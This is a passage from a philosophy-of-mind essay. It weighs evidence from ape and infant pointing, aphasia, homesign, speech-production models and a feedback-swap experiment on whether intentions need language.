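
### Telling someone who doesn't know

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, looked for behavior closer to informing someone than to just getting food from a keeper. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide a treat under one of three cups. A second experimenter, the bonobo's partner, was behind a barrier that either blocked the partner's view of the cups or had a window in it. After someone removed the barrier, the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was. If the partner found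 the treat, the bonobo would get it.

Three male bonobos each did 24 trials in which the partner had seen the treat being hidden and 24 in which he hadn't. Their odds of pointing were less than a third as high when he knew where the treat was. They also pointed faster when he didn't know. The effect may not have held for all three animals. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the primatologist Catherine Crockford, who called the study a valuable contribution but said at least two of the three showed the effect.

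These bonobos are also imperfect examples of creatures without language, since one of them, Kanzi, was famous for learning to communicate with a keyboard of symbols.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, explains the result by the rewards the bonobos received. During training, the partner always saw where the food went and found it, so the bonobos learned that they didn't need to point. The trials with a window looked just like training, but in the trials without one, a bonobo that failed to point got the treat only a third of the time.

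Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning in their data and found none. That counts against the bonobos having learned the difference during the test, but less against Tauzin's suggestion that they had already learned from people that pointing is rewarded. In larger experiments without such practice, Tauzin and his colleagues found that both apes and human infants could adjust how they pointed, but only infants did so to give an ignorant partner more useful information.

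Even on the more generous reading, the bonobos may have wanted their partner to lift the right cup without caring what he knew, a possibility Townrow and Krupenye leave open. The evidence for purpose in apes is therefore much better than the evidence for communicative intention. But the host's steering of the conversation doesn't require a communicative intention either.

Human infants may go further before they can talk. *Growing Communicators* reports that they reach for things beyond their grasp by six months and start holding things out to people at nine or ten months. According to *Developmental Paths of Pointing for Various Motives in Infants*, infants in different cultures begin to point between 9 and 12 months, often before their first words. Some points are requests, but others don't help the infant get an object. *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*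 describes experiments in which infants pointed more at something an adult was looking for if she hadn't seen it fall. They pointed less when an adult repeatedly showed no interest in what they pointed at.

An infant who points at a lost object may want to help, to share her interest or to hear what the object is called. *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States* considers these explanations for why infants pointed differently depending on what their partner knew. The infants were equally familiar with both objects, so they probably weren't asking for information. But they might have been sharing their interest with the experimenter rather than informing anyone.

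On all these readings, the infant points for a purpose, and at twelve months she probably doesn't hold that purpose as an English sentence. This counts against the claim that people acquire purposes by learning to talk. But it doesn't show that a child could develop purposes without hearing language, because she has been listening to speech for a year. Pointing and speech also seem to develop together, since infants who don't point with the index finger by twelve months are at higher risk of a language delay a year later.

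### Adults who lose their language

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. People with aphasia can show whether a person needs words at the moment of acting, which is what the language requirement is about. Most of them had language for decades, so they can't show whether anyone could become capable of purposes without it.

*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., with global aphasia, which impairs both speaking and understanding language. Both had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 pictures out of 60, and P.R. named 2. Yet both could still understand events without words, so the damaged areas can't be necessary for this. Those areas are active in healthy people during the task, so someone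 looking only at brain scans might have concluded that understanding an event takes language.

Understanding an event is different from having a purpose, but to take the test, S.A. and P.R. had to grasp what the researchers wanted and keep trying to do it, even when they couldn't find the names. It is hard to describe this without saying they did it on purpose.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* challenges the use of such cases. Worse language was associated with worse reasoning in the patients it describes. The paper argues that the people in the well-known case studies have mostly lost grammar, and that they can still match single words to pictures and may still have some inner speech. S.A. and P.R. both did well at word-picture matching. A host with their injuries might not be able to construct "keep them off the divorce" but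 could still think the word "divorce". The paper prefers to test people with chronic Wernicke's aphasia who can't produce meaningful language and whose inner speech is probably disordered too.

A larger stroke is likely to damage more than language, which may also explain the link between severity and reasoning. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study in which Van Mourik and colleagues gave nonverbal tests to 17 people with global aphasia. One group had almost normal attention, memory and intelligence. Another had trouble mainly with attention and recognition. The rest were severely impaired throughout and could express only emotions, through their faces. Other researchers repeated the tests with 29 people and found that attention and memory were worse in those with more severe aphasia, but only four of the 29 had severe aphasia.

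If thought required language, the almost unimpaired group of patients should not exist. One clear case of thought without language would refute the claim, however many other patients do badly. But it is hard to show that a case is clear, because a person who can't speak or follow speech may still have a few words in her head.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* used brain stimulation to briefly inhibit part of Broca's area, a left frontal region that helps with grammar, in healthy volunteers. They became worse at a linguistic reasoning task but not at a deductive one. Inhibiting another frontal region seemed to have the opposite effect, but the drop in deduction was not statistically significant. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) studied people with brain damage and traced a reasoning network to the right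 frontal lobe, whereas most people's language depends mainly on the left hemisphere.

The separation between language and reasoning in the brain isn't complete. *Seeing inferences* notes that a region overlapping Broca's area is active when people take in the premises of a verbal problem. They may be holding the premises in words, or two functions may share a location.

These experiments test reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about purposes. But deduction is the kind of thinking that looks most like manipulating sentences. If people can deduce while part of their language system is not working, it would be surprising if they needed that part to want something, such as a change of subject.

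### Adults who never had a conventional language

Some deaf people grow up in hearing families who don't sign, without a school or community where they could learn a sign language. They invent systems of gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their relatives. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* describes how the gestures develop. A child makes one, and her relatives have to guess what she means. If they guess wrong, she changes the gesture or gives it up. The orangutans did much the same with the keeper, but the child keeps a successful gesture and uses it as a kind of word.

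A child who had no purpose until she had a sign for it would have no reason to invent the sign, so she must want to convey at least some things before she has the means to do so.

However, homesigners are not entirely without language. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) point out that deaf children introduce features of word structure, grammar and meaning into their homesign systems. They argue that the children can also create the beginnings of phonology, the small stock of forms from which a language builds its words. Homesign therefore counts against the idea that people must hold their purposes in a language they learned from others, but it doesn't rule out that they need some language-like code, which they might make themselves.

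In Nicaragua, many homesigners reach adulthood without learning a sign language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that they mix easily with familiar and unfamiliar people and show no social impairment. But after a lifetime of watching others, they did not understand that someone may act on a false belief.

If the homesigners don't understand that beliefs can be mistaken, Davidson's argument implies that these sociable adults never do anything on purpose, which is very hard to accept. He could reply that they do understand error and that the tests require something more demanding. But he would then have to count homesign as enough of a language to supply the concept of belief, which would save his argument only by making its language requirement much easier to meet.

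### Movements and the intentions behind them

According to the language of thought hypothesis, a purpose that isn't in English might still be built like a sentence. But some of what guides action doesn't seem to be sentence-like at all. Motor representations, the states that prepare and monitor small movements such as grasping and placing, seem to be an example. When the host picks up the potatoes, motor representations set the width of her grip and the path of her arm in a way she couldn't put into words if she tried.

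*Motor Representations Aren't Intentions* argues for the claim in its title, based on work by Butterfill and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia. The argument depends on the difference between what a representation is about and its format. A stranger can show you the same route to the station in two formats, by drawing a line on a map or by writing a list of instructions. Format also limits what a representation can be about. A sentence can easily say that there could not be a mountain with an inaccessible summit, but no map can show this.

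According to this argument, intentions combine with beliefs and desires in reasoning, so they have the format of propositions, the kind of thing a sentence states. Motor representations have a different format. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* recounts how Butterfill and Sinigaglia support this by comparing two people who imagine playing basketball. A former player's imagination is constrained by the limits of her own body, while someone who only knows how the game goes can imagine moves they could never make themselves. If the formats differ, motor representations are not intentions.

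Some philosophers, including Elisabeth Pacherie and Chiara Brozzo, have argued that some motor representations are intentions. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* also questions whether intentions must be exclusively propositional. If an intention can be partly propositional and partly motor, a difference in format doesn't show that intentions and motor representations are separate.

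Whoever is right about the word "intention", the two kinds of state have to work together. When the host means to pass the potatoes, her fingers have to open to fit that dish. Inference might connect the two states if both were propositional, but no rule of inference leads from "pass the potatoes" to a particular grip. Philosophers call this the interface problem.

*Intelligent action guidance and the use of mixed representational formats* sets out a partial answer from Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie, in which the intention that guides an ongoing action combines a concept of the action with what the agent currently perceives, and so becomes more specific. The paper adds that practical reasoning itself often uses mixed formats. *Embodied skillful performance* reports Carlotta Pavese's answer that a series of transformations turns the intention, together with information about where the object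 and the limbs are, into motor commands. It is easier to see how such a process could use the position of an object than how it could use a sentence. The problem is smaller if intentions are not wholly sentence-like to begin with.

Motor representations on their own are therefore weak evidence against the concept requirement. They guide how the host passes the potatoes, but they can't represent her reason for passing them just then, which involves lawyers and a friend's feelings.

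### Concepts without sentences

Whether animals and infants have concepts depends partly on what "concept" means. *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* adopts a definition from cognitive science, "a nonlinguistic psychological representation of a class of entities in the world". By that definition, an ape with a mental category of food has a concept without having language. *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* instead treats concepts as the building blocks of the thoughts that sentences express, much as words are the building blocks of sentences. An ape's category of food might not be a concept in that sense. Some of the argument over the concept requirement is therefore only about which definition to use.

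A more substantial question is whether creatures without language can combine ideas as we combine words. *Undercompression errors as evidence for conceptual primitives* cites evidence that twelve-month-olds can reason by elimination, inferring that an object in one of two places must be in the second if it isn't in the first. The paper takes this to support structured thought before language, but an infant might reach the answer without any sentence-like thought. *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* separates what infants think about from the form of their thoughts, though it allows that some contents may require a certain form.

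Chimpanzees do less well at reasoning by elimination. In one version of the task, an experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a treat. An ape choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch to the other pair about two thirds of the time. Chimpanzees in an earlier study switched 52% of the time, so they made some use of the evidence but often passed up a certain treat. The researchers suggested that, without language, chimpanzees judge what is likely and have no concept of certainty. When *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* repeated the test with a mixed group of great apes, the apes switched 60% of the time, which is even closer to chance.

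So language, or something that comes with it, may make reasoning more exact. Human concepts still don't have to be in a language-like code. The usual argument that they do is that we can combine them freely, as when the host has one thought about lawyers, potatoes and Portugal, whereas maps and pictures each seem suited to a narrow range of subjects. In *Breaking the language barrier*, Williams answers that a mind could have several special-purpose systems that share their concepts. The host's concept of her friend, for example, might be used both in a mental map of the table and in a ranking of which topics would hurt whom. Each system would be limited, but together they could represent as wide a range of subjects as sentences do. This shows only that a mind could work this way, not that people's brains do, but it means that the host could think of the divorce as a divorce without an inner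 sentence in any code.

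## Is what a speaker means settled before the words are chosen?

The host may not need an inner sentence to steer the conversation, but she has to speak aloud to ask about Portugal. Most psychologists who study speech think she first works out what to say and then finds words for it. If they are right, there is a moment when the meaning of her question is complete but she has chosen none of its words. Others think there is often no such moment, because people work out what they mean partly by saying it.

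### One question, from purpose to sound

The best-known version of the majority view is a model that the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt published in 1989. *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use* describes it more briefly. Suppose someone at dinner has just mentioned lawyers, and the host asks a guest called Sam, "Did Ruth give you the photos from Portugal?"

In Levelt's model, her question begins with a communicative intention in Grice's sense, here to get Sam to tell her whether he has the photos. Levelt mostly leaves aside further aims, such as getting everyone to stop talking about the divorce. He allows, though, that they may affect what a speaker chooses to say and even how fast or loudly she says it.

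The speaker then has to choose information that will serve her intention, a stage Levelt calls macroplanning. The information can be indirect. Someone who wants a window closed may just say that it is cold.

In microplanning, she gives this information a form that language can express. She can present the same event as Ruth giving the photos or as Sam getting them, and her choice affects both the verb and the subject of the sentence. She also keeps track of what Sam already has in mind. If he knows which photos she means, she can call them "the photos".

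The result is the preverbal message. In a simplified version of Levelt's notation, hers would look something like this:

?(PAST(GIVE(RUTH, PHOTOS, SAM)))

The question mark means she is asking rather than asserting, and PAST puts the event before the moment of speaking. A fuller version would mark Sam as the person she is talking to, so that she calls him "you". The words in capitals stand for concepts, not English words. GIVE, for example, stands for someone causing a thing to pass to someone else.

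Levelt calls the next component the Formulator. It begins with grammatical encoding, in which it searches the speaker's mental dictionary for entries whose meanings match parts of the message. At this point it retrieves only a word's meaning and grammar, which together make up its lemma. The lemma for "give" makes the giver the subject of the sentence and allows two orders for the rest, "give you the photos" and "give the photos to you". The host is more likely to use the first order if "you" becomes available before "photos".

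Phonological encoding adds the sounds. Because a word's pronunciation can change with the words around it, as when "want to" becomes "wanna", the Formulator builds a plan for each stretch of speech instead of stringing together stored pronunciations. A short-term store holds the plan until the muscles of the chest, throat and mouth are ready to carry it out. These muscles produce about fifteen speech sounds a second, far too many to choose one by one.

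Meanwhile, the host monitors herself. She interprets her own voice with the same system she uses to understand other people. Levelt thought that this system could also inspect the plan for a word before she said it. In one of his examples, a speaker describing a pattern said "a v-, a horizontal line". The speaker seems to have stopped after the first sound of "vertical", which left little time to hear the mistake, understand it and react.

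### Why the message is not yet in words

Levelt separated intentions from words because people can often carry out a communicative intention without speaking. In one of his examples, Simon wants Hanna to believe that Wubbo, a man they know, is an astronaut. He could say so or show her a picture of Wubbo in a spacesuit. Either way, he also wants her to know that he intends her to believe it. If he decides to speak, the message contains only the claim that Wubbo is an astronaut, and Hanna has to infer Simon's intention.

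It is harder to show that the message itself is wordless. The tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows what she wants to say but can't produce the word, doesn't settle the question because she may already have chosen the word. In Levelt's model, she has found the word's lemma and is missing only its sound, and she may even know its first letter. Her difficulty does show that a speaker can have the meaning without being able to retrieve the sound.

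Slips of the tongue have the same limitation. Levelt discusses a recording of a college interview in which a student, asked what kind of tragedy *Othello* is, replied, "I don't know the way … play well enough, sir." He seems to have blended the sounds of "well" and "play", as nothing suggests he was thinking about a way. The error therefore probably occurred after he had selected both words.

Better evidence comes from how people choose words. According to *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use*, experiments and speech errors indicate that one concept can briefly activate two or more words with related meanings, though the speaker normally uses only one. If the concept were already a particular English word, it is hard to see why other words would compete to express it. A defender of the language requirement could suppose that the speaker has an inner English sentence and then looks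 for an outer one, but the inner sentence explains nothing about how she speaks.

In Levelt's model, the message has to be conceptual. To describe a flat, a speaker needs more than a mental picture of it. She has to decide to say something about the picture, such as that the table is in front of the window. The model therefore fits the concept requirement, at least for the content of each remark. Levelt did not think that all thought has this form. He allowed for spatial and musical thinking that takes it on only when a person wants to talk.

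### Fitting a thought to a language

The message isn't in English, but it must specify what English grammar requires. English verbs require a tense, so the host has to specify that the giving is in the past, whether or not this matters to her. A Chinese speaker includes the time in the message only if it is relevant. Similarly, English distinguishes two distances with "this" and "that", while Spanish distinguishes three. Spanish speakers presumably see distances much as English speakers do, but they have to divide them differently before they can talk about them.

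The American psycholinguist Dan Slobin called this "thinking for speaking" in *From "thought and language" to "thinking for speaking"*. Brown and Levinson (2009), in *Language as Mind Tools*, quote his description of it as "a special form of thought that is mobilized for communication". A speaker picks features of an event that fit some conception of it and are easy to express in her language. An English speaker will probably say that a dog ran out of the house, while a Spanish speaker will probably say that it left the house running, because Spanish tends to express direction in the verb and manner afterwards, if at all.

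Researchers have compared languages by asking people to narrate a picture book about a frog. Winskel reports that speakers of Spanish, Turkish and English, whose grammar distinguishes ongoing from completed events, tend to use this distinction when two things in a picture happen at once. German and Hebrew grammar has no such distinction. However, these findings describe what people say, and two people who describe a picture differently may have noticed the same things in it.

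*Imagery for speaking* (2008) treats Slobin's idea as a dynamic version of the Whorfian hypothesis, the view that the language people speak shapes how they think. Levelt drew a more limited conclusion. Children have to discover what information their language requires, and they make characteristic mistakes on the way. By adulthood, they have learned to include that information automatically, without checking the grammar each time.

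The host has to use a tense when she asks her question in English, but the grammar isn't her reason for asking it. A Chinese-speaking host could ask it for the same reason without marking tense.

### How far ahead people plan

In Levelt's model, the components all work at the same time, each on a different part of the sentence. A speaker saying "John played in Amsterdam last week" can start putting "John played" into words while still thinking about where he played, and can be saying it aloud before she has thought about when. If the host had to finish the whole message before starting on the grammar, and all the grammar before the sounds, there would be long silences between sentences.

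Some features of speech require looking ahead. On its own, "sixteen" usually has its stress on the second syllable, but in "sixteen dollars" the stress moves to the first, so the speaker must already know something about the next word. Speech errors suggest the same thing. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) cites the slip "John dropped his cuff of coffee", in which the speaker must have been preparing the sounds of "coffee" before finishing "cup". Timing experiments also indicate that people store several stretches of speech in advance, since each extra one adds about 10 milliseconds to the time needed to retrieve the next.

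This evidence is mostly about sounds and shows planning over a few words. We can't infer much from it about how much of the meaning a speaker has settled. She may know roughly where a long story is going without knowing how the current sentence will end.

According to *Timing in Conversation*, many studies have confirmed that people also plan what to say while they are still listening, although listening makes their planning slower and more prone to error. The host might be preparing her question about the photos before the guest who mentioned lawyers has finished speaking.

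Levelt's own account allows people to start a sentence before they have settled everything it will mean. In one of his examples, a student being interviewed said "I", hesitated and said "I" again. Levelt thought the student might have started before finally deciding what to say, because he had already been silent for an uncomfortably long time. Once he had begun with "I", he needed a verb that could take it as a subject.

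Levelt maintained that each part of the message comes before the words for that part. In his model, trouble finding a word doesn't directly change what the speaker is trying to say. She may notice the trouble by listening to herself, aloud or inwardly, and then decide to say something else. Levelt acknowledged that evidence of a more direct influence would count against his model, but he judged that researchers had not found any.

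### Who composes the message?

Levelt explains how a message becomes speech but says little about how a speaker arrives at the message. He wrote that "where intentions come from is not a concern of this book". The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this left out the hardest part. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he called Levelt's Conceptualizer, the component that produces messages, "ominously powerful".

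The host's message already contains who gave what to whom and when, and that she is asking about it. Dennett argued that most of the work of composing the question is over by the time the Formulator receives this message. If a kind of inner speaker who knew what to say did that work, we would have to ask how the inner speaker decided what to say, which is the original question again. Sellars had stopped a similar regress by denying that volitions are actions.

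Levelt could reply that nothing inside the host has to understand the message to build it. His Conceptualizer works by if-then rules, such as one that produces an assertion whenever the speaker intends to vouch for a claim, and a simple mechanism can follow such a rule. This avoids the regress because following the rule doesn't require another message. But the rule applies only once there is an intention and something to assert, and it doesn't explain where those came from. Levelt admitted that "the Conceptualizer" was a convenient name for a varied set of activities that needed further explanation. Dennett's objection shows that the model is incomplete, but not that speakers have no preverbal messages.

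Dennett's alternative borrows from Pandemonium, an early artificial intelligence program by Oliver Selfridge that Dennett praises in Edge's *Intuition Pumps*. Such a program consists of many simple processes, or "demons", none of which understands the whole task. Each demon signals when it detects its target, and the strongest signals decide the outcome.

As Lind and colleagues explain it, Dennett thought that specialised circuits in the brain compete in a similar way for control of what a person says. No circuit can perform or order a speech act alone. Together they produce several variations of what she might say, usually without her noticing, and within milliseconds some gain strength and others fade. She has what Dennett calls a mind-set, rather than a finished intention, and it limits which variations can win. She often learns exactly what she is saying as she says it.

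When the host hears "lawyers", she may have several remarks half ready. She could mention the potatoes next to her hand or Sam's tan, or tell the story about the ferry. She may also feel an urge to ask who the lawyer is, as anyone would, but her mind-set weakens it. "Photos" might come to mind because Ruth was showing some around before dinner, and having that word available might turn a vague idea of asking about the holiday into a question about Ruth's photos. On this account, she need never have had a complete plan to ask about them before the word appeared.

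According to Lind and colleagues, the psychologist Bernard Baars held a similar view. He proposed that the brain's executive systems send only approximate instructions. In his account, the brain then develops several competing plans with slightly different meanings, and specialised subsystems fill in the details. Lind and colleagues also quote the linguist Per Linell, who held that communicative intentions often start out vague and become more precise as the speaker puts them into words.

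Levelt's view also allows for some competition. The student had heard almost the same question from the other interviewer a few minutes earlier, and Levelt suggests that he was silent because he couldn't decide whether to point this out or politely admit again that he didn't know. Levelt thinks this competition ends before the student prepares the message, whereas Dennett thinks it can continue while the speaker is choosing words, and that the words can change what he is trying to say.

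I don't think Dennett's account can do without a purpose altogether. Something has to favour the remark about the potatoes over the question about the lawyer, and it has to work six times in an evening, with different remarks competing each time. Calling it a mind-set leaves its form open, but it does what the host's purpose was supposed to do. Dennett could accept this, since he held that a system has purposes if attributing them explains its behaviour well. His account doesn't need a finished message before each remark, but it keeps something that lasts from one remark to the next.

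Gibbs (2012) goes further by questioning most scholars' assumption that an intention is a private mental act that comes before speech. He proposes that utterances can arise from self-organisation, in which order emerges from many interacting influences without a controller, and that people can therefore speak intentionally without underlying intentions driving what they say. This would fit Anscombe's warning against looking for the real intention in an inner event that starts an action. It is less clear that the proposal gets rid of intentions in the broader sense of patterns that direct what people do. If the host's remarks organise themselves around avoiding one subject all evening, we were trying to explain that same organisation when we said that she intends to avoid it.

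### Saying something in order to think it

Words might also help create the thought that a speaker expresses. In *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, Frankfort (2024) defends this view for thinking that involves language, and accepts that some thinking doesn't. A person deciding what to order may say to herself, silently or aloud, "I'll have the fish." Frankfort argues that saying this contributes to the content of the thought. On this view, she makes the decision by saying the sentence, rather than putting into words a decision she had already made.

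This sounds close to the language requirement, but Frankfort doesn't make purposes depend on earlier sentences. He says an intention causes and guides the whole utterance, from working out what to say to articulating it. If people had to reason their way to every intention, and reasoning were itself intentional, they could never start. Frankfort concludes that some intentions form spontaneously. The host's purpose could have formed this way, even if she only worked out exactly what she wanted to know about the photos as she asked.

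A child can learn words well before she has the thoughts that go with them. In Dennett's *Verbal Language as a Communicative System* (1992), a mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" to a child who doesn't know what most of this means. The child starts repeating it near the stove and elsewhere, as a kind of commentary on what she is doing. Once the words are familiar, she can begin to use them to sort and compare her experiences. Dennett calls this a laughably crude sketch and offers it as speculation. If something like it is right, language gives people new things to think about and new ways to correct themselves. But the child must already have been able to want things before she learned to use the words this way.

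### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

If people find out what they mean partly by listening to themselves, we should be able to mislead them by changing what they hear. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tried this at Lund University in Sweden. They used the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the print colour. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey", but most people feel some pull towards reading the word.

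The 78 participants included in the analysis each saw 250 words, with about two seconds between them. They wore sound-insulating headphones and heard their own voices through a microphone. An experimenter in a hidden room recorded them saying "grey" and "green", which in Swedish are *grå* and *grön*. On four later trials, when a participant said one of these words, the system blocked it and played the recording of the other. A participant who correctly said "grey" would hear her own voice say "green". The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also appeared after four ordinary trials, so that participants wouldn't guess from it that the words had been swapped.

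Lind and colleagues planned 312 exchanges. They abandoned 16 because they couldn't get a good recording in time, and dropped 12 in which the participant had actually given the wrong answer. They also excluded the 129 exchanges after a participant first noticed something odd, since she would then have been listening for tricks. This left 155. The researchers interviewed every participant afterwards, with increasingly pointed questions, to find out which of these she had noticed, and counted even a vague suspicion as a detection.

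Participants were much less likely to detect an exchange when the recording was well timed. In 92 exchanges, the recording lagged the participant's speech by 5 to 20 milliseconds, the range the researchers had set in advance. Participants detected 32% of these and were certain about only 4%. When the timing was worse, they detected about 55%.

That left 91 undetected exchanges across both groups. The table illustrates participants' responses with the case in which they said "grey" and heard "green".

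| What the participant did | Example | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the word from the headphones | Answered "green" | 35 |
| Corrected a mistake she hadn't made | Said "no, grey" or "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Gave the right word, but said in the interview that she had been correcting herself | Answered "grey" | 27 |
| Gave the right word, with no clear sign of what she believed | Answered "grey" | 14 |

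The first three rows add up to 77, or 85% of the undetected exchanges. In these, the participants apparently believed they had said the word played in their headphones. After ordinary trials, they reported their own words correctly 99.4% of the time, so the question wasn't confusing them.

The 85% figure covers only the exchanges that participants did not detect. Of all 155 exchanges, they accepted the wrong word as their own in about half. The 27 cases in the third row are weaker evidence than the others because they depend on what people remembered about a single word after the test. Without them, there are still 50 exchanges in which participants immediately reported or corrected something they had never said.

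This is a problem for Levelt's account of self-monitoring. If a speaker can check the plan for a word before she says it, she should know that she planned "grey". She could also feel her mouth form the word and hear it through the bones of her skull. Lind and colleagues conclude that either the inner check doesn't operate while people speak aloud, or what they hear can override it.

They also questioned the evidence from interrupted words like "v-". In another experiment, they told people to read aloud and stop as soon as the headphones played a wrong word. The readers had planned the correct word, so an inner check could not have caused them to stop. In preliminary results, slightly more than half of the interruptions still came within 350 milliseconds. Hearing may therefore be fast enough to explain many of the quick corrections that seemed to require an inner check.

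### The dispute over the result

In 2015, speech researchers at University College London published three objections. They calculated that participants had detected about 73% of the exchanges, which would hardly suggest that people depend on hearing themselves to know what they mean. Counting the 129 excluded exchanges and the 14 unclear cases as detections gives 207 out of 284, which matches their figure.

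The Lund group replied that someone who has caught one trick will look out for the next, and that this tells us little about how people ordinarily listen to themselves. They also gave a figure that doesn't depend on excluding later trials. Participants detected 38% of their first exchanges, and half of those they detected were badly timed. I think this answers the objection about the numbers. But it doesn't support their stronger claim that speakers always use the sound of their voices as evidence of what they have said. A substantial minority of people also did notice the exchange.

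The London group also doubted that the experiment had changed how people heard themselves. A recording of one's own voice sounds unfamiliar, and participants could still hear their real voices through bone. The recording may only have distracted them, in which case a stranger's voice might have had the same effect. The experiment didn't include a test with a stranger's voice, so this remains possible. The Lund group answered that they would welcome that result, because they think people use any plausible evidence to work out what they said. Their position is consistent, but it means they can no longer claim that hearing one's own voice is special.

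The remaining objection was that the Stroop task is unusually demanding. Participants had to suppress the written word while naming the colour, and people correct themselves less when they are busy with something else. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* repeats this point and the 73% figure, and concludes that the experiment is not conclusive evidence against the view that speakers monitor themselves by comparing intended and perceived speech. The Lund group thought the task made monitoring unusually easy, because it gave participants a clearer standard than anyone has in ordinary conversation. There was one right answer, it had just been on the screen, and participants had got nearly every previous answer right.

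Both descriptions of the task seem accurate. The right answer was easy to know, but the word in the headphones was the mistake people tend to make on this task. It also began with the same two consonants as the word the speaker had said. Lind and colleagues accept that not just any word would fool people. They expect that someone who names a picture of a cat and hears herself say "mat" would distrust the headphones, because "mat" makes no sense as an answer.

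### One word and a whole evening

The participants were wrong about which word they had said, but they may still have known what they had meant to say. In 42 of the 77 accepted exchanges, they took the word in the headphones for their own slip and corrected it to the right colour, so they knew what the answer was supposed to be. Even those who answered "green" may have thought they had misspoken, since the question on the screen was about what they had said, not what they had intended.

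Lind and colleagues recognise this limit. They point out that asking participants about their intentions would have been uninformative, because the instructions had already settled that everyone intended to name the colour of the print. The experiment supports the idea that people infer what they have said, but it doesn't test Dennett's suggestion that an intention becomes definite only as the person speaks.

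Lind and colleagues describe a similar result in typing. Experimenters secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and inserted new ones. The typists took credit for the corrections and blamed themselves for errors they hadn't made. They too judged what they had done by what appeared on the screen, and they could feel responsible for an error only because they knew what they had been trying to type.

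To test intentions, researchers would need to change words that speakers had chosen freely. This is difficult because they have to predict what someone will say and have a recording ready. (It is much easier with a language model, since an experimenter can place words in its reply.) Lind and colleagues imagine such a test at a dinner party. A guest who is offered more dessert says "no" but hears himself say "yes". They predict that if everyone approves, he may conclude that he wanted more all along. If the others complain that they haven't had any yet, he may insist that he meant to refuse.

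This is plausible for dessert, because a guest may have no firm view about a second helping until someone asks. The same group also found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps what they chose for something else. The researchers take this to show that people can't simply look inward to find out why they made a choice. The host's account of her own evening might be partly a reconstruction too.

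But suppose the host was wearing the headphones, and when she asked about the photos from Portugal, she heard herself ask about the papers from the lawyer. She might well believe she had said that. She would also be horrified and start apologising or reach for the potatoes, and the words she had just heard can't explain why.

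## Can an intention be a pattern that governs speech?

The host chose her remarks well. She noticed that talk of selling a house was leading towards the divorce, and she asked something that people would want to answer. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that a remark can be clever without any clever thinking before it. He called the view that such thinking must come first the intellectualist legend, and argued that it would make intelligent action impossible.

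### Planning to plan

According to the legend, a chef recites a recipe to himself and then cooks, and the host tells herself what would change the subject and then says it. But people can also think well or badly about what to say. The host could have thought of many irrelevant sentences, and it took good sense to think of a relevant one. If good sense always came from earlier thinking, she would first have had to think about what to think about, and before that about how to do so, and she could never begin. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, compared this to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it, so nobody has any to lend in the first place.

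A second regress starts once she has her sentence. "Keep them off the divorce" doesn't mention estate agents or second-hand sofas, so she has to see for herself that these are dangerous topics. If she added a sentence to help her see this, it would be general too, and she would have to see how it applied. Ryle borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil agrees but still can't see that it follows. More sentences of this kind won't help, because he lacks the ability to use them.

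Ryle accepted that people often plan what they do. His argument shows only that some intelligent action happens without planning, which is enough to refute the claim that people must silently state every purpose before acting on it.

A defender of the language requirement could reply that the host doesn't have to consult her sentence, because it might be stored in her brain and work automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* describes recent philosophers who say something similar about knowledge. It objects that if a hidden state happens to operate at the right moments, the state doesn't explain why the person acts well. That objection seems hasty, since a mechanism can explain a success without being intelligent itself. But the defender's reply weakens the case for requiring language, because if a stored sentence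 can guide the host without her reading it, it does so through its effects, and something that isn't a sentence could have the same effects.

Ryle thought that doing something on purpose doesn't involve an extra, hidden act. A clown and a clumsy man may trip in the same way, but the clown trips on purpose because he has rehearsed it, waits until the children can see him and takes care not to get hurt. These facts describe a skill, which is a standing ability rather than a hidden event. Ryle also distinguished people who regulate what they do from things that merely run well. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but he would credit the intelligence to the clockmaker and the trainer.

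### Learning rules before one can state them

Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, found a similar regress in the plausible idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. A rule about a word is a sentence that mentions the word, so a child could understand the rule only if she already had a language for talking about words. To learn that language, she would have to obey its rules, which would take a third language, and so on.

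Sellars didn't think the problem could be solved by saying that the child only has to conform to the rules, however she comes to do it, because a toddler who happens to push a bishop along a diagonal isn't playing chess. He also rejected the suggestion, which he gave to an imaginary philosopher called Metaphysicus, that the child becomes aware of the rules before she has any words for them. Being aware that something is required is already a move in reasoning, which a person can get right or wrong, so the child would have to learn to make that move too.

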